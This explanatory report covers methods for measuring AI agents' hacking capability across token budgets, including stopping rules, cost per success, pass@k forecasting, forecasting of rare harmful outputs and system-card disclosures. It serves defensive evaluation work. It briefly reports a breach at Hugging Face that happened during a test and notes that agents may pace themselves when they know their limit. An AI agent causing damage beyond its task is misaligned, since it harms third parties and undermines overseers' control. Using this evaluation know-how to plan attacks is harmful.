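*When Agents Slow Down* gives a rule for when to start again, for open-ended tasks in which every version of a solution gets a score and the best one counts. Suppose one group makes n independent attempts and another makes m. The best attempt overall is equally likely to be any of the n + m, so the first group wins with probability n/(n + m). On the Elo scale, this is a lead of

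400 × log₁₀(n/m)

Making ten times as many attempts therefore adds 400 points on any such task. If a single run gains more than 400 points from ten times the tokens, the agent is making good use of its earlier work and should continue. If it gains less, the tokens are better used on new attempts.

In the paper's experiment, four agent systems worked on 14 problems, with up to 100 million tokens per session. At small budgets, several gained more than 400 points for each tenfold increase in budget, but in the pooled results all four had fallen below that rate by the largest budget. The rule is easiest to apply to cyber ranges that give credit for each step, because most hacking tests record only success or failure.

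Evaluators don't need to do separate short runs. If the log records when each long run succeeded, they can cut the run off at an earlier point to see what a smaller budget would have achieved. Kassianik and colleagues consider such comparisons the most credible, because the model, the task and the run are all the same. However, the method can't show what a budget larger than the original would achieve. DeepSeek v4 Pro appeared to gain almost nothing from a larger budget on Cybench, but its runs had a low limit, so the comparison covered only small budgets. The method may also mislead if the agent knows its limit and paces itself accordingly.

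For an actor who can try only three times, the main result should be the chance of at least one success in three full-length runs.

### What the agent can find out

During an evaluation, the agent should learn only what a real attacker would learn. A test of operations inside a live network should therefore not tell the agent whether an attempt succeeded, and should end the run if the agent sets off an alarm. McFadyen and colleagues consider feedback on correctness most realistic where an outside check already exists, such as running code or verifying a formal proof.

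The number of answers an agent may submit also affects its score. On TerminalBench, models made 90% of their eventual gain from resubmitting within five submissions if they were told whether each answer was right, but needed 14 if they weren't. On Humanity's Last Exam they needed 12 or 13 either way, while three or four were enough on the other three benchmarks. A limit of five would therefore have lowered some scores considerably and had little effect on others.

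When the model gets no feedback on its attempts, the evaluator also has to decide which answer counts. An evaluator who gives credit for any correct answer assumes that the attacker can recognise it. Counting only the last answer may be too strict, because the attacker may be able to pick out a correct one. In a small pilot by McFadyen and colleagues, a model that chose among the answers recovered much of the difference between the two scores on some benchmarks.

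A larger budget can help or hurt an agent depending on what it knows at the start. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) includes an astronomy task scored by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and negative for predictions worse than always guessing the average. When agents had no extra information about the task, a longer budget lowered the average score from −0.43 to −0.71, perhaps because they pursued a wrong approach further. With some information, a longer budget raised the score from −0.61 to −0.38. With the most information, every run matched the reference score and budget made no difference. A tester who gives an agent less information than an attacker would have could therefore wrongly conclude that long runs are useless.

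### When to stop

Let y be the average score at a given budget, in percentage points, and let the cap be the largest budget tested. McFadyen and colleagues measure how fast the score is still rising with

g = [y(cap) − y(cap/2)] / log₁₀(2)

g is the gain from the last doubling of the budget, divided by log₁₀(2), or about 0.30, to convert it to points per tenfold increase. Growth is called weak if g is below 1, meaning that the last doubling added less than about 0.3 points.

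Small tests can't measure such a small gain reliably. Five runs at each of 71 CTFs make 355 runs, so each success adds 0.28 percentage points. If one run first succeeds in the second half of the budget, g is 0.9, which counts as weak. A second such run raises g to 1.9, which no longer counts as weak. With five runs at each of 12 FrontierMath problems, one late success gives a g of 5.5. Even with no late successes, the true gain from the last doubling could be as much as 5 percentage points, or about 17 per tenfold increase.

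A low g is therefore a reason to stop only if the test is large. The evaluator should also check why the failed runs ended. If most used up their tokens, a larger budget might help. If a turn limit or a timeout stopped them, the curve may be flat only because of that limit. If the agent gave up, the evaluator can prompt it to continue, as an attacker easily could.

AISI treats a score that is still rising at the cap as a lower bound on what the model can do. It is working to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking when extra compute stops helping the model solve new tasks.

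### From 5% to 30%, and then what?

A rising curve is little guide to its ceiling, as an example from AISI shows. A model succeeds 5% of the time with two million tokens and 30% with 50 million. The budget grew 25-fold, which is 1.4 tenfold increases, so the 25-point gain is about 18 points per tenfold increase. This is far above the threshold for weak growth, and the obvious next step is to extend the line.

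But other curves also pass through both points. The table compares the straight line with two S-shaped curves, one that eventually reaches 100% and one that levels off at 35%.

| Budget | Straight line | S-curve with a ceiling of 100% | S-curve with a ceiling of 35% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 25 million | 25% | 21% | 26% |
| 50 million | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 100 million | 35% | 40% | 32% |
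| 500 million | 48% | 66% | 35% |
| 5 billion | 66% | 90% | 35% |

The straight line must be wrong eventually, since it passes 100% at about 400 billion tokens. At 500 million tokens, the three predictions range from 35% to 66%. A measurement at 25 million would barely help choose between them, because with 100 runs the standard error is about 4 percentage points. The slope at the cap doesn't help either, since g is still about 14 on the curve that is about to level off.

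*EdgeBench* (2026) similarly suggests that the nearly linear improvement of people in a long coding contest may be only the early part of an S-curve. The curve for AI agents could bend for a further reason. Tillman expects gains to weaken once a model uses more compute on a task than it used per task in training. If so, the bend could come at a budget that only the developer knows.

### The cheapest budget is not the ceiling

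AISI suggests that evaluators look for the budget with the lowest expected cost per success. That budget can be far too small to show what the model can do.

The table counts every run as using its whole budget. This slightly overstates the usage of longer runs, because some of them succeed early and stop.

| Budget per run | Success rate | Tokens spent per success |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 million | 2.8% | 54 million |
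| 2 million | 5.0% | 40 million |
| 3 million | 8.1% | 37 million |
| 10 million | 17.5% | 57 million |
| 50 million | 30.0% | 167 million |

The model uses the fewest tokens per success at a budget of about three million tokens, where it succeeds only 8% of the time. If the success rate is zero up to a budget B₀ and then rises linearly with the logarithm of the budget B, the number of tokens per success is proportional to B / ln(B/B₀). This is lowest at e × B₀, about 2.7 times the budget at which successes begin, however far the success rate continues to rise at larger budgets.

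The minimum also comes from an average over tasks, so a particular task may need a larger budget. If a spy has only one target, and reaching it takes at least 30 million tokens, runs of three million tokens will never succeed. The evaluator should find the minimum to estimate what attacks cost, then test larger budgets to find which tasks the model can do.

### What fifty failures rule out

Suppose a model fails at a task in all 50 runs, at $10 each. The rule of three, the same 3/n limit applied to Irregular's unsolved tasks, gives a 95% upper confidence limit of about 6% on the true success rate. The exact limit is 5.8%, the rate p at which (1 − p)^50 equals 5%.

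At a 6% success rate, each success would cost $10 / 0.06, or about $167. After spending $500 without a success, the evaluator still can't rule out an attack that costs $167, which the groups Irregular has in mind could easily afford. Ruling out every cost below $1,000 would take about 300 failed attempts, at a total cost of $3,000.

The result applies only to runs of the same length with the same set-up. If a task needs 30 million tokens, every run limited to two million will fail, and the rule of three will give a misleadingly low upper limit on the success rate. Spreading the runs thinly across many tasks doesn't help much either. If a model tries each of 50 tasks once and fails them all, its average success rate is probably below 6%, but its rate on any one of them could be as high as 95%.

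Fifty failures don't show that a $167 attack is likely, either, because the true success rate may be zero. Irregular recommends that evaluators include the cost of tools and of people who helped the model when they report what they spent on an unsolved task.

### Forecasting from cheaper runs

Several methods try to predict the results of many attempts from a few. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) count the successes on each problem. They assume that success rates across problems follow a beta distribution, which has two adjustable parameters, and choose the parameters that best explain the counts. They then use the fitted distribution to calculate pass@k for a much larger k. They also make more attempts at the problems that look hardest, because pass@k at large k depends mostly on those.

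This forecasting method was more accurate than the usual one, which draws a straight line through the early results on logarithmic axes, when checked against 10,000 real attempts per problem. The early results often follow a trend set by the easier problems, which doesn't last. But the more accurate method assumes that attempts are independent, so it doesn't apply to an agent that learns from its failures.

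A forecast like this depends heavily on the assumed distribution. Two of the imaginary benchmarks started at 1% on the first attempt but ended at 63% and 1% after 100 attempts. A second attempt at each task would distinguish the two, but adding more tasks would not.

Singh and Singh (2026) prove in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* that, except in special cases, n attempts per task can't determine pass@k for any k above n, however many tasks there are, unless the evaluator assumes something about the spread of difficulty. Using the 10,000-attempt records from Brown and colleagues' experiments, they calculated what range of values for the share of problems still unsolved after 1,000 attempts would be consistent with 16 attempts per problem. Across four combinations of model and benchmark, the highest value in the range was between 1.5 and more than 2,600 times the lowest.

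With 64 attempts per problem, the range on three of the four was much narrower or almost gone. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the beta method still understated the remaining failures by a factor of at least 85. Nearly all of those failures came from one problem out of 127, so the overall score was off by only about 0.2 points, but the error would matter a great deal to someone who needed that problem solved. Singh and Singh recommend separately publishing the measured results, the range of answers the data allow, and any forecast.

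Jones, Tong and colleagues tackled a related problem, in which a company tests a model on a few hundred requests and then releases it to users who will send far more. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), they proceed in four steps:

1. For each test request, estimate the probability p that the model produces the harmful behaviour, even if it is tiny.
2. Convert each p to a score, −log(−log p), which spreads out the very small values.
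3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating the score to the logarithm of how rare such a request is.
4. Extend the line to predict the most dangerous request among, for example, 90,000.

The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 requests to predict misuse among 90,000. The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. The forecasts were too low, the more dangerous error, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

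Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude and did not test attackers who adapt to the model or a change in the kind of request after release. Most of their misuse experiments also measured the probability of a particular short output, which is much easier to estimate than the chance that an agent completes a 50-million-token attack. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reduces the computation needed to estimate individual probabilities, and its forecasts were reliable on a set of 7,725 requests. The method still needs a representative sample of what people will ask.

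Predicting what one longer run would achieve is harder. *EarlyEval* (2026) uses records of other agents to predict how a run will end, then stops the run early to save money. On one benchmark, it reproduced the ranking of 16 agents almost exactly (rank correlation 0.991). But a correct ranking doesn't show how much any agent could do with more tokens. Stopping unpromising runs could also miss the late successes that a large budget is meant to reveal.

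Extrapolating from short tasks to long ones has a similar weakness. Ord proposed in 2025 that an agent runs a constant risk of failure throughout a task, but has since concluded that the risk probably falls as the task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) cites an analysis that describes this with the curve

S = exp(−(t/s)^κ)

where t is the length of the task, s sets the scale and κ is between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models. A κ of 1 would mean a constant risk. For a task ten times as long as the agent's 50% time horizon, the constant risk predicts 0.1% success, a κ of 0.9 predicts 0.4% and a κ of 0.6 predicts 6%.

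However, the paper shows that results from many different tasks can't reveal whether the risk of failure falls as an agent works through a task, because the same curve would appear if every task had a constant risk but some tasks were riskier than others. To predict how an agent will do on a particular long task, an evaluator therefore needs evidence from that task, such as repeated runs or a record of each step. AISI lists forecasting from lower-budget runs as an open question and is developing its own methods.

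### What laboratories disclose

System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, give some of this information. Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes four tests of the model's ability to find or exploit software flaws. The table shows what Anthropic reports with each result.

| Test | Limit on each run | Number of runs |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 300 turns | Five per flaw, with and without prompts to keep trying |
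| ExploitGym | Two hours and six hours | Not given |
| Firefox 147 | Not given | Five per type of crash |
| OSS-Fuzz | Not given | Not given |

The ExploitBench entry is the most useful because it shows the effect of persistence directly. The model captured an average of 11.8 of 16 possible markers of progress, and 12.6 when the software told it to keep trying after it stopped early. ExploitGym has results at two time limits, but hours are hard to compare between models that write at different speeds. None of the four entries includes a cost. The OSS-Fuzz entry doesn't give a budget, so readers can't tell whether the model could have gained full control of more than 17 targets with a larger one.

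OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that its capability results are a lower bound and that longer runs could reveal more capability. It also plots the model's resistance to jailbreaks against the number of attempts the attacker makes. The model passes at n attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them, so its pass rate is one minus the attacker's pass@k, with k = n. The same kind of curve would be just as useful for measuring hacking ability.

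Cost figures are less common. Irregular's article on cost per success named two exceptions, the system cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra's successful runs would have cost substantially less than GPT-5.6 Sol's if both models had the same token prices. That comparison leaves out failed runs, which made up nearly all of the cost in Irregular's earlier examples. Failed runs probably matter here too, because most of the medium and hard challenges remained unsolved.

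### The case against very large budgets

Large budgets are expensive mainly because a test has many tasks and each task needs several runs. AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average. At that price, running each of 71 tasks five times costs about $3,550 per model, which is little compared with the cost of developing the model. With a billion tokens per run, at $1 per million, the same test would cost $355,000.

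Evaluators may be shorter of time than of money. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some testers are getting far less time with models before release, while compute costs are rising sharply. METR had ten business days of access to Mythos 5.1. An evaluator with a fixed budget may learn more from another 20 runs of ordinary length than from one very long run. Long runs also give an agent more time to do damage, and the Hugging Face breach happened during a test.

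Evaluators can save much of the expense by first giving every task a moderate budget, then giving a large budget only to the tasks that remain unsolved. Averaging the results as if every task had received the same effort would then be misleading.

Large budgets can also exaggerate the danger if the test is more forgiving than real conditions. Allowing up to 999 submissions with an instant verdict on each is a reasonable model of someone testing exploits offline, but a poor one of an intruder on a monitored network or a novice who waits a week for each laboratory result. In those cases, a test with fewer attempts gives a more accurate answer.

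Some successes may cost more than any actor would pay. If a model needs $1 million of tokens to steal something worth $10,000, restricting its release for that reason would deprive legitimate users of the model for no benefit. Not every success is therefore a reason for alarm, but evaluators should still look for expensive ones because the price may fall. At Irregular's illustrative rate, the $1 million attack would cost $10,000 in two years. A company that sells access to a closed model could note the result and add safeguards as the price falls, but a company about to publish a model's weights has to decide beforehand because it can't recall them.

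### What a report should state

- Which actor the test represents, and how much money, time and how many attempts that actor has.
- The model version, the scaffold, whether safeguards were on, and whether the software prompted the agent to keep trying.
- The limit on each run in tokens, turns, hours and money, and the share of runs that reached it.
- The number of runs per task, and what the agent learned after each attempt.
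- The score at several budgets, with margins of error and the slope at the cap.
- The expected cost per success, including failed runs, with the date and the token prices.
- For each unsolved task, the number of runs, the money spent and the highest success rate not excluded.
- Any forecast, separately from the measurements, with its assumptions.
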